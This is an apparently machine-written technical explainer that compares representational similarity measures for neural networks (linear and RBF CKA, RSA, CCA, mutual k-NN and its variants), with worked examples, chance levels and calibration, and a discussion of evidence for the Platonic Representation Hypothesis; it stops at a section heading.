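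tr(*KL*) = tr(*XX*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ) = tr(*Y*ᵀ*XX*ᵀ*Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖².

The same step gives tr(*K*²) = ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖² and tr(*L*²) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖², and therefore

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

The matrix *Y*ᵀ*X*, divided by *n* − 1, holds the covariance between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. These divisors cancel in the ratio, so comparing the similarities between inputs gives the same number as summing the squared covariances between units, without having to match units across the networks.

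For A and B, the products of corresponding entries of *K* and *L* sum to about 572.3. The inner products of A's unit with B's first and second units are 19.75 and 13.5, and their squares also sum to about 572.3. The sizes of the two matrices are 28.75 and 20.27, so linear CKA is 572.3 / (28.75 × 20.27), or about 0.98. The angle between the matrices is about 11 degrees.

The choice of formula depends on which matrices are smaller. With 50,000 inputs, each Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries, while the matrix of covariances between one network's 768 units and the other's 4,096 has about 3.1 million. With 1,000 inputs, the Gram matrices are smaller.

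*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) describes RSA and linear CKA as closely related, since both in essence compare *XX*ᵀ with *YY*ᵀ. RSA is identical to linear CKA if it uses squared distances, centres both distance tables by rows and columns, and takes the cosine between them. Centring converts the squared distances to inner products up to a factor of −½, which appears in both tables and cancels in the cosine.

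### The weight of high-variance directions

Linear CKA does not treat all directions in a layer equally. Write *u*ᵢ for the eigenvectors of *K* and *λ*ᵢ for their eigenvalues, and *v*ⱼ and *μ*ⱼ for those of *L*. Each eigenvector has one entry per input and describes a pattern of variation across the inputs. Its eigenvalue measures how much of the layer's variance follows that pattern. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the score as

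CKA = Σᵢⱼ *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)² / (√Σ*λ*ᵢ² √Σ*μ*ⱼ²).

The term (*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)² is 1 when the two patterns coincide and 0 when they are uncorrelated. The mean squared correlation in CCA uses the same terms without the eigenvalues.

Suppose that each of two layers has one pattern with 90% of its variance and ten patterns with 1% each. If the layers share only the large pattern, linear CKA is 8,100/8,110, or 0.999, and the mean squared canonical correlation is 1/11, or 0.09. If they share the ten small patterns and the large ones are uncorrelated, linear CKA is 0.001 and the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.91.

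Networks A and B are a milder case. A's only pattern nearly matches B's largest, which accounts for 84% of B's variance. A has no counterpart to B's other pattern, which accounts for the remaining 16%, but this lowers the score only from 1 to 0.98.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same concentration in trained networks. In pairs of small image classifiers, the Gram matrices acted alike on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, but the number of shared directions was far below the layers' widths. The layer just before the output had about ten shared directions, the same as the number of classes in the data.

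The weighting can also change which systems look most alike. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how well activity in different brain regions aligned across people and with models. Replacing Pearson with Spearman correlation in RSA barely changed the regional scores, which correlated at 0.99 with the original scores. CKA scores correlated with the original scores at 0.91. They were higher in a region of the visual cortex that responds to objects and lower in early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

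### Other kernels

A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to two activation vectors. The inner product is the simplest example. Kernel CKA replaces it with another kernel in each network, centres the rows and columns of the two resulting matrices, and takes their cosine as before. The usual alternative is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, exp(−*D*²/(2*σ*²)), where *D* is the distance between the vectors and the bandwidth *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Because this kernel depends only on distances, rotating a layer's activations still doesn't change the result, and the layers can still have different widths.

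With a small bandwidth, all distant pairs have a similarity close to zero, so the differences among their distances stop mattering. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a kernel as emphasising local similarity. If *σ* is 0.4 times each network's median distance, *a* and *d* have a similarity below 0.001 in both A and B, so the difference between their distances, 7 in one and 5.83 in the other, no longer matters. The similarity between *b* and *c* is 0.36 in A but 0.11 in B. The RBF score is still about 0.99, partly because each input has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself in both networks.

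When the bandwidth *σ* is very large, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA because the kernel is approximately 1 − *D*²/(2*σ*²). Centring removes the constant and turns the squared distances into inner products, and CKA's normalisation cancels the remaining factor. Kornblith and colleagues set *σ* as a fraction of the median distance, so the score does not change when all activations double. They found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

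### Finding the corresponding layer

Researchers have no independent measure of how similar two trained networks are, so they cannot check similarity scores directly. The layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 is a minimal substitute.

One test used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer except the output, a similarity index succeeded if the highest-scoring layer in another copy was the one at the same position. The layers within each network differed in width, so an index had to work across unequal widths to succeed. Guessing among the nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time.

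The same test on translation networks used ten Transformer encoders and the 75,804 tokens of 3,000 sentences. All layers in these encoders had the same width. The test used activations from four points within each of 12 sublayers, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over these points.

| Index | Convolutional networks (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
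| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA without normalisation | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, *σ* = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, *σ* = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
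| RBF CKA, *σ* = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of a layer's activations. On the convolutional networks it did no better than guessing, and only CKA was reliable. Normalisation was essential to CKA, whose numerator alone found the right layer 22.2% of the time. On the Transformers, CCA with squared correlations did better than linear CKA at three of the four points, in one case by 95.2% to 73.6%.

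The test therefore supports CKA most strongly for small convolutional classifiers. It also checks only the order of the scores. An index can rank the right layer first whether that layer scores 0.95 or 0.4, so passing the test does not show what either score means.

### What a score implies about decodable information

Linear CKA is the cosine between *K* and *L* treated as vectors, so it is 1 only when *K* = *sL* for some positive number *s*. By the equivalence proved above, the two centred layers are then the same apart from padding, rotation and overall scale. For the inputs used, every ratio of distances is the same in both layers, and weighted sums of units can compute the same quantities from either layer.

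*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) extends this reading to scores below 1. It represents a task as a target vector *z* with one number per input, for example 1 for every photograph of a kitchen and 0 for the rest. A linear decoder estimates *z* as *Xw*, a weighted sum of the units' activations. Suppose *w* maximises (1/*n*)*z*ᵀ*Xw* − (*b*/2)‖*w*‖², where *b* sets the penalty for large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = *X*ᵀ*z*/(*nb*), so the decoder outputs *Kz*/(*nb*). The other network's decoder outputs *Lz*/(*nb*), and the inner product of the two outputs is *z*ᵀ*KLz* up to a constant factor.

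If the entries of *z* are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the average of *z*ᵀ*KLz* over many tasks is tr(*KL*), the numerator of CKA. Normalising this gives CKA. Linear CKA therefore measures how closely the best decoders of two layers agree, on average over such tasks. It emphasises high-variance directions because a decoder penalised for large weights makes little use of low-variance ones. If the penalty is on the size of the output instead, the same argument gives the mean squared canonical correlation, for layers of equal width.

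Agreement on average does not guarantee agreement on a particular task. Take the target (0, 2, −3, 1) for the inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Its inner product with A's centred activations is zero, so A's decoder outputs zero for every input. B's decoder outputs (2, 6, −12, 4), up to a constant, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the target. The target can therefore be decoded almost perfectly from B but not at all from A, even though their linear CKA is 0.98. For this reason, Harvey and colleagues also derive scores for the tasks on which two layers agree most and least.

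The average also covers unusual tasks. Because the entries are uncorrelated, the answer for one photograph of a kitchen gives no indication of the answer for a nearly identical one. Most tasks of practical interest are smoother, meaning that similar inputs tend to have similar answers. Harvey and colleagues outline a version that draws smoother tasks but leave its full study to later work. They also show that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between decoders, but the converse can fail when the difference between *K* and *L* is spread over many dimensions.

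Different relationships between layers can produce the same intermediate score. Suppose two layers share one pattern of variation, which accounts for two thirds of the variance in each. The remaining third in each layer comes from a pattern uncorrelated with everything in the other layer. Their linear CKA is 4/5, or 0.8. Now suppose two layers share both patterns, but the variance is split equally between the patterns in one layer and seven to one in the other. Their linear CKA is 8/(√2 × √50), which is also 0.8. In the second case, rescaling two directions turns one layer into the other, and the layers contain the same information in Almudévar and Ortega's sense.

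Changing a network's width can lower the score even when the network still computes the same function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicating or rescaling a feature changes how much it contributes to the Gram matrix. If one adds a copy of network B's second unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, later layers receive the same input as before. The linear CKA between B and this widened version is 0.977, slightly lower than the 0.982 between B and A.

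Conclusions about mechanism need further evidence for the same reason. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences from RSA scores to mechanisms could explain contradictory findings about whether deep networks resemble primate vision. Harvey and colleagues cite an opposite case, in which the scores would make similar mechanisms look different. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in 2019 that recurrent networks of different designs solved the same task with similar dynamics but different representational geometry.

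## What does agreement between neighbourhoods show?

CKA and RSA use every pair of inputs, including pairs with nothing in common. Huh and colleagues doubt that all these pairs matter. They suggest that two models can both be good without agreeing on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. An alternative is to check only whether two networks place the same inputs close together. Mutual k-NN, the usual score for this, provides the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

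### Mutual k-nearest neighbours

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run both networks on the same *n* inputs and record one layer of each.
2. Divide each activation vector by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. In each network, list the *k* other inputs closest to each input *i*. Call these lists *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*). The set of inputs in which one looks for neighbours is the gallery.
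4. Count the inputs that appear on both lists, divide by *k*, and average over all *n* inputs.

As a formula,

mutual k-NN = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

The lists contain inputs, so the two layers can have any widths. The score is 1 if every input has the same *k* neighbours in both networks and 0 if no input has any of the same neighbours in both.

Step 2 has to be left out of the four-input example because network A has only one unit. Dividing by length would turn 1, 3 and 7 all into 1, and 0 has no direction. The original distances give the following lists.

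| Input | Others, nearest first (same in A and B) | Distances in A | Distances in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *c*, *d* | 1, 3, 7 | 1, 3.16, 5.83 |
| *b* | *a*, *c*, *d* | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 3, 5 |
| *c* | *b*, *a*, *d* | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 3.16, 4 |
| *d* | *c*, *b*, *a* | 4, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 5.83 |

Mutual k-NN is 1 at *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, although most of the distances differ. At *k* = 3 it would be 1 for any two networks, because each list would contain all the other inputs.

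Unrelated networks also share some neighbours by chance. If *N*_B(*i*) is a random selection of *k* of the other *n* − 1 inputs, each member of *N*_A(*i*) is in it with probability *k*/(*n* − 1), so the expected score is also *k*/(*n* − 1). With four inputs, this is 1/3 at *k* = 1 and 2/3 at *k* = 2.

Mutual k-NN depends only on the order of the distances from each input. If A responded to *d* with 700 instead of 7, the order in every row of the table would stay the same, so mutual k-NN would still be 1, while linear CKA would fall from 0.98 to 0.84. But in B, *c* is almost equally far from *b* and *a*, so a small move of *a* from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.1) makes it *c*'s nearest neighbour. This lowers mutual k-NN at *k* = 1 from 1 to 0.75 but hardly changes linear CKA. At *k* = 2 the score stays at 1, because *a* and *b* have only swapped places among *c*'s two nearest neighbours.

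### Cycle-kNN and CKNNA

Huh and colleagues also consider several variants. In one, cycle-kNN, an input *i* counts if at least one of its *k* nearest neighbours in network B has *i* among its own *k* nearest neighbours in network A. The score is the share of inputs that count.

Cycle-kNN and mutual k-NN scores are hard to compare, although *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes cycle-kNN as the stricter measure. In the four-input example, cycle-kNN at *k* = 1 is only 0.5. The nearest neighbour of *c* is *b*, but the nearest neighbour of *b* is *a*, so the path from *c* does not lead back to *c*. The path from *d* fails in the same way. Comparing network A with itself would also give 0.5. With long neighbour lists, a path can easily lead back by chance, because only one of *k* attempts has to succeed. For 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, random lists would give a cycle-kNN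 of about 9% and a mutual k-NN of about 1%.

CKNNA, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, lies between mutual k-NN and CKA. It is computed like CKA, except that a pair (*i*, *j*) counts only if *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* in both networks. As *k* grows towards the number of inputs *n*, CKNNA approaches CKA. If every included pair counts equally, regardless of similarity, the sum in the numerator is the total number of shared neighbours, which is *nk* times mutual k-NN.

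### Comparing every pair of distances from an input

Mutual k-NN at a single *k* ignores the order of neighbours within each list and all inputs outside it. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole order with questions of the form "is *x* closer to *y* or to *z*?" Its Triplet Similarity Index is the share of these questions with the same answer in both networks. Without ties, two independent representations score 1/2 on average, whatever their widths and the number of inputs.

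Soares and colleagues prove that, if no distances are tied, the index is 1 exactly when mutual k-NN is 1 for every *k* from 1 to *n* − 2. If the index is 1, the two networks agree on all questions about each input *x*. The answers determine the order of the other inputs by their distance from *x*, so the networks also agree on that order and on the *k* nearest neighbours for every *k*.

Conversely, suppose the lists agree at every *k* up to *n* − 2. The lists of length 1 show that *x* has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The lists of length 2 add one input, which must be the second nearest in both, and so on up to place *n* − 2. Only one input is left for the last place, so the whole order agrees. In the four-input example, *n* − 2 is 2, so the scores at *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 are enough to show that all the comparisons agree.

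The equivalence holds only when the scores are perfect at every *k*. With 1,024 inputs, there are 522,753 pairs of other inputs to compare by their closeness to each *x*. Which input in a pair is closer can be determined from a list of the ten nearest neighbours of *x* only if one is on the list and the other is not. There are 10 × 1,013 = 10,130 such pairs, about 2% of the total.

Two representations can order the distances between inputs identically without agreeing on the distances themselves. With many inputs, the order can be enough to recover the arrangement, as Edelman noted, but it can also fit many different arrangements. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that two representations can agree on the order of all distances and still have a CKA close to zero if the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs.

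### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The difference between order and distance matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks are converging to a shared model of the world, even across modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text). Huh and colleagues propose that an image and its description are two projections of the same events, and that a network that models either one well therefore ends up modelling the events.

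Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge as models grow. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

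They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Consider a contrastive learner, which is trained to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under their assumptions, its best representation *f* satisfies

*f*(*x*) · *f*(*y*) = log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] + constant,

where *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that *x* and *y* occur together. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often they do so than if they were independent. Now suppose that every event has exactly one image and one description, and that different events have different ones. The probabilities are then the same for images as for descriptions, so the vision model and the language model have the same inner products up to a constant. The constant cancels when one computes squared distances, so all the distances agree.

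Shi and colleagues point out that this conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for the hypothesis, which comes from neighbour lists. Real captions also omit most of what an image shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires a one-to-one correspondence, and that models with access to different information cannot converge completely. For example, they note that language may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put into an image.

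### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues first compared their 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 images and *k* = 10. They grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks they solved, counting a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

The comparison across modalities used language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, trained to classify images, fill in hidden parts of images (MAE), learn from images without labels (DINOv2), or match images with captions (CLIP). The inputs were 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each paired with its caption.

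They averaged each language model's activations over the caption's tokens and took each vision model's activations at the class token, an extra position that summarises the image. Because transformers often have a few extremely large activations, they capped values above the 95th percentile before dividing each vector by its length. They then computed mutual k-NN at *k* = 10 for all pairs of layers and kept the highest score for each pair of models.

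The score rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text, and more capable vision models also aligned better with language models. CLIP models, which learned from captions, scored higher than the others, but their lead shrank after further training on image classification. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

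The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours at any one pair of layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences that still need explaining.

The evidence for the trend in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also depends on the choice of measure. The researchers started with CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They had a reason to prefer neighbours, but they switched to them after seeing this weaker result. When they varied *k* in CKNNA, the trend was clear for small *k* and less conclusive for large *k*. Most of the measures they tried ranked pairs of the 78 vision models similarly, so the choice matters more across modalities than within one.

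Whether large activation values are capped can reverse the trend. Shi and colleagues measured how scores at the middle layers changed with size in BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions. They first subtracted the average score for randomly paired inputs. With the original preparation of the activations, the rank correlation between size and score was 0.84 for mutual k-NN and 0.70 for CKA. When they divided the vectors by their length but did not cap large values, the correlations were −0.92 and −1.00. This result covers one model family at one depth, whereas Huh and colleagues used the best pair of layers.

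*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also finds the trend in newer language models when the captions are informative enough. This fits the original finding that longer, more detailed captions raise the score. Scores between vision and language models remain far below those between models of the same modality. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that the trend weakens when the gallery is much larger.

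### Do the networks share relations or distances?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared scores with those for shuffled image-caption pairs and found that the trend largely disappeared for CKA but remained for mutual k-NN. This suggested that models converge only in their local neighbourhoods. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that mutual k-NN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they compare networks locally and globally, each with and without requiring distances to agree.

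The minimum spanning tree is the global counterpart to the neighbour list. It is the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* inputs with the smallest total length. It can be built by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless earlier links already connect them. In network A, this links *a*–*b* and *b*–*c*, skips *a*–*c*, and then links *c*–*d*. Network B has the same tree. The score is the share of the *n* − 1 links that two trees have in common.

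To include distances, You and colleagues give each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1,

exp(−|log *D*_A − log *D*_B| / *τ*),

where *D*_A and *D*_B are its distances in the two networks, each divided by the 90th percentile of that network's distances. The smaller *τ* is, the more closely the distances have to agree. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at *τ* = 1, 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1 and almost zero at *τ* = 0.01.

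You et al. applied these measures to 12 language models and 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 image-caption pairs and *k* = 10. They used the best pair of layers and calibrated the scores against shuffled pairs. When the measures ignored distances, all 204 language-vision pairs scored above chance on both neighbours and trees, and scores generally rose with model size. The two scores ranked the model pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). Requiring distances to agree reduced both scores, as measured by the average share of the original score that remained.

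| Strictness | Neighbour score retained (%) | Tree score retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* = 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| *τ* = 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| *τ* = 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The scores were bound to fall because the weights never exceed 1, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Calibration aside, the 39% at *τ* = 0.1 is what one would get if two models' distances to every shared neighbour differed by about 10%, so the numbers are not evidence of wild disagreement about those neighbours.

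The trend with model size also flattened as *τ* decreased, for both neighbours and trees. A smaller weight does not by itself explain this, so it is a better reason to doubt that distances converge. The results were similar with cosine similarities instead of distances, with a definition of distance based on the local spread of the points, and for 143 pairs of video and text models. Neighbours and trees differed mainly under the strictest requirement, *τ* = 0.0001, where 89.7% of the image-text pairs still had a neighbour score above chance but only 40.2% had a tree score above chance.

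### Does the spanning tree measure global structure?

You et al. conclude that relations converge globally as well as locally. Shi et al. dispute the global part, because a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. No other link to that input is shorter, so the procedure reaches this one while the input is still unconnected and must include it. These links make up at least half of any tree, and all of the tree in the four-input example.

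Shi and colleagues found that, across 136 pairings of a vision model with a language model, nearest-neighbour links made up a median of about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The high correlation between tree and neighbour scores is therefore unsurprising. But nearest-neighbour links already made up 84% to 85% of each tree, so a figure near 88% was almost inevitable and does not show that global structure differs.

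The remaining links, which join separate groups of nearest neighbours, provide a fairer test. They overlapped more than expected by chance in 93% of the pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size. In BLOOMZ at the last layer, the correlation was 0.57, with a *p*-value of 0.23 after correction for multiple tests. The models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but it is unclear whether larger models share more of it.

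### Is the order the same and only the scale different?

Two networks might rank the distances between inputs in the same order and differ only in the sizes of those distances. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen when two contrastive learners with different training objectives learn from the same data. In their idealised model, if one learner's squared distance between two inputs is *D*, the other's approaches 2(1 − exp(−*D*/(2*t*))), where *t* is a fixed positive number. This function always increases with *D*, so both learners rank all distances in the same order. It also flattens out, so the second learner compresses large distances and CKA stays below 1 however much data there is.

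If pretrained models differed in this way, a suitable increasing curve would convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the squared distances for each of the 136 model pairs and then allowed any increasing curve. At the median, the curve explained only a further 0.04% of the discrepancy at the middle layers and 0.12% at the last layer. Most of what the line left unexplained was scatter, with some pairs of inputs closer together in one model and some in the other. They also trained image networks on 500,000 images with the two contrastive objectives. All 64 pairs of these networks failed even the test for agreement on neighbour lists.

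Vision and language models agree on order more than chance would predict, but a score of 0.16 implies that most of their nearest neighbours differ. They therefore disagree on order as well as distance.

It is also unclear how local the agreement is. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, an input's neighbours are the closest 1%, and in a varied collection they may share little more than a general subject. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) divided the inputs into clusters and found much stronger alignment between cluster centres than among the inputs within each cluster. Shi and colleagues also found that fixing the layers in advance, instead of choosing the best pair, did not change the sign of the trend in calibrated CKA with language-model size in any of the four families they tested.

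## Do wider networks agree more, or do their scores only rise with width?

Larger models usually have wider layers, so width may be one reason similarity scores rise with model size. Wider networks may represent their inputs more similarly, but some scores also rise with width when the two representations are unrelated. Separating these effects requires knowing what score unrelated layers of the same widths would get.

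### Early findings on width

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the number of filters per layer between groups. They compared the networks within each group by projection-weighted CCA and found that wider networks were much more similar to each other. They had expected this because of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network does well because it is likely to contain a small sub-network with lucky starting weights. Two large networks would then be more likely to contain the same sub-network. The more similar networks were also more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and test accuracy.

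Morcos and colleagues compared a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer of every network, whatever its width, so the number of units can't explain this trend. They also mention a theoretical reason to expect agreement. In the limit of infinite width, the units of a layer behave like random draws from one distribution of functions, so two layers with enough units would contain nearly the same functions. But if that distribution were the same at every width, subsets of 128 filters would be equally similar at every width, so the distribution itself must have changed with width.

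Kornblith and colleagues found a similar trend with CKA in 2019. As they widened small CIFAR-10 classifiers, the networks became more similar to one another and to the widest network in the experiment. Similarity levelled off at smaller widths in the early layers than in the late ones.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) reports an exception among very large networks. The study trained ResNets with up to ten times the standard width, and others with up to 224 layers, and used CKA to compare the layers within each network. The very wide and very deep networks contained a block structure, a long run of consecutive layers with almost the same similarity matrix. This structure also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it seems to depend on a network's capacity relative to its training set. Across networks with different starting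 weights, layers outside the block were fairly similar, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar.

Inside the block, a single pattern of variation accounts for most of a layer's variance. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest in both layers, linear CKA reduces to (*u*₁·*v*₁)², the squared cosine between the two dominant patterns. Successive layers of one network share the same dominant pattern and score close to 1, while separately trained networks have different ones and score low. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant pattern, the block structure almost disappeared. The layers in the block also contributed little to the task, since linear classifiers trained on their activations barely improved from one layer to the next and deleting some of these layers had little effect on accuracy.

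In a later paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the dominant pattern to a small group of images that share a simple property, such as background colour. The images and their shared property can change with the starting weights. A low CKA between two very wide networks may therefore reflect disagreement on only a few unusual inputs.

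### How CKA rises by chance

Suppose two layers of width *d* respond to *n* inputs with independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The Gram matrices *K* and *L* then have the following averages.

- A diagonal entry such as *K*ᵢᵢ is a sum of *d* squares, so it averages *d*, and its square averages *d*² + 2*d*.
- An off-diagonal entry is a sum of *d* products of independent numbers, so it averages 0, and its square averages *d*.

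In the numerator of CKA, tr(*KL*), each of the *n* diagonal positions contributes *d*² on average and the other positions contribute nothing. The total is *nd*². In the denominator, tr(*K*²) averages *n*(*d*² + 2*d*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*d*, which is *nd*(*n* + *d* + 1), and tr(*L*²) has the same average. The ratio is

*nd*² / (*nd*(*n* + *d* + 1)) = *d* / (*n* + *d* + 1).

For large matrices, the ratio of the averages is close to the average of the ratio. Centring removes one of the *n* dimensions in which a unit's responses can vary, so *n* − 1 replaces *n* and the chance level becomes *d*/(*n* + *d*). This is 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs and 0.8 when there are four times as many. All of this apparent agreement comes from the diagonals, because every input resembles itself in both networks.

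If the widths are *p* and *q* and there are *n* inputs, the same calculation gives √(*p*/(*n* + *p*) × *q*/(*n* + *q*)). For layers of 768 and 4,096 units, the result is 0.59 with 1,024 inputs, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.03 with 50,000.

Width also inflates the score when there is some real agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives an example in which each unit mixes a signal that both layers share with noise of its own. If the correlation between corresponding units is *ρ*, linear CKA with unlimited inputs is *ρ*². With *n* inputs, the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices agree to the extent *ρ*², but the diagonals still agree completely, so the score is approximately

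(*d* + *nρ*²) / (*d* + *n*).

This is an average of 1 and *ρ*², with weights *d* and *n*. For 1,024 inputs and *ρ* = 0.5, it gives the following scores.

| Width | CKA with unlimited inputs | CKA with 1,024 inputs | Chance level with 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Someone who measured only the third column would conclude that wider networks agree more, although the agreement is the same in every row.

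In simulations with unrelated layers, the mean canonical correlation was highest when the width and the number of inputs were about equal, then fell as width increased further. RSA scores stayed near zero at every width because RSA leaves out the diagonal of each similarity matrix and its correlation subtracts the average similarity.

The chance level of mutual k-NN on *n* inputs is *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of width. For any activations, this is exactly the average score over all ways of shuffling which input in one network is paired with which input in the other. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 1% whether a layer has 200 units or 8,000.

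### Effective dimension

Real activations are not independent random numbers, but shuffling gives an exact chance level for CKA too. Averaged over all possible shuffles, every diagonal entry of *L* becomes tr *L*/*n*. Because the rows of a centred matrix sum to zero, every other entry becomes −tr *L*/(*n*(*n* − 1)). Multiplying by the entries of *K* and adding up gives tr *K* tr *L*/(*n* − 1). Shuffling does not change the denominator of CKA, so the average shuffled score is

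√(*D*_K *D*_L) / (*n* − 1), where *D*_K = (tr *K*)² / tr(*K*²),

and *D*_L is the same quantity for *L*. *D*_K is an effective dimension. If a layer's variance is spread evenly over ten directions, it is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and ten others have 1% each, it is only about 1.2.

Width therefore sets an upper limit on the chance level but does not determine it. A wide layer dominated by one pattern, like those in a block structure, can have a chance level close to zero. In practice, wider layers tend to have higher chance levels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared models of different widths within two families of vision models, using the same 1,024 images throughout. The combined width of the two layers had a correlation of 0.88 with the score that only 5% of shuffled pairings exceeded.

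In the four-input example, the effective dimension is 1 for network A and 1.37 for network B. The average CKA over all 24 ways of pairing their inputs is therefore √1.37/3, or 0.39, compared with 0.98 for the real pairing.

### Calibration

Calibration measures how far a score exceeds the scores of shuffled pairings. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calibrates the score for one pair of layers as follows.

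1. Compute the score *s* for the real pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take as the threshold *τ* the score at the 95th percentile.
4. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*.

The *p*-value is the share of all the scores that are at least as high as *s*. If the two representations are unrelated, the real pairing is like any shuffled one, so its score is equally likely to have any rank and lands above the threshold at most 5% of the time. This holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffles have to preserve the groups.

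For A and B, we can compute CKA for all 24 pairings. The real pairing has the highest CKA, 0.9818. Swapping B's responses to *a* and *b* gives the next highest, 0.9158, which is the threshold. The calibrated score is (0.9818 − 0.9158)/(1 − 0.9158), or about 0.78, with a *p*-value of 1/24.

Dividing by 1 − *τ* matters because subtracting *τ* lowers the maximum score to 1 − *τ*. With many inputs, shuffled scores vary little, so *τ* is close to their average. In the last row of the earlier table, calibration gives roughly (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, the correct value. Subtraction alone would give 0.05 there and 0.20 in the first row, so wide networks would then seem to agree less.

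Calibration does not correct the maximum CKA, which can be below 1 for layers of different widths. If one layer spreads its variance evenly over 768 directions and another over 4,096, their CKA cannot exceed √(768/4,096), or 0.43, even with unlimited inputs and the best possible match. As one model becomes wider than the other, this maximum can fall and hide growing agreement.

### Choosing the best pair of layers

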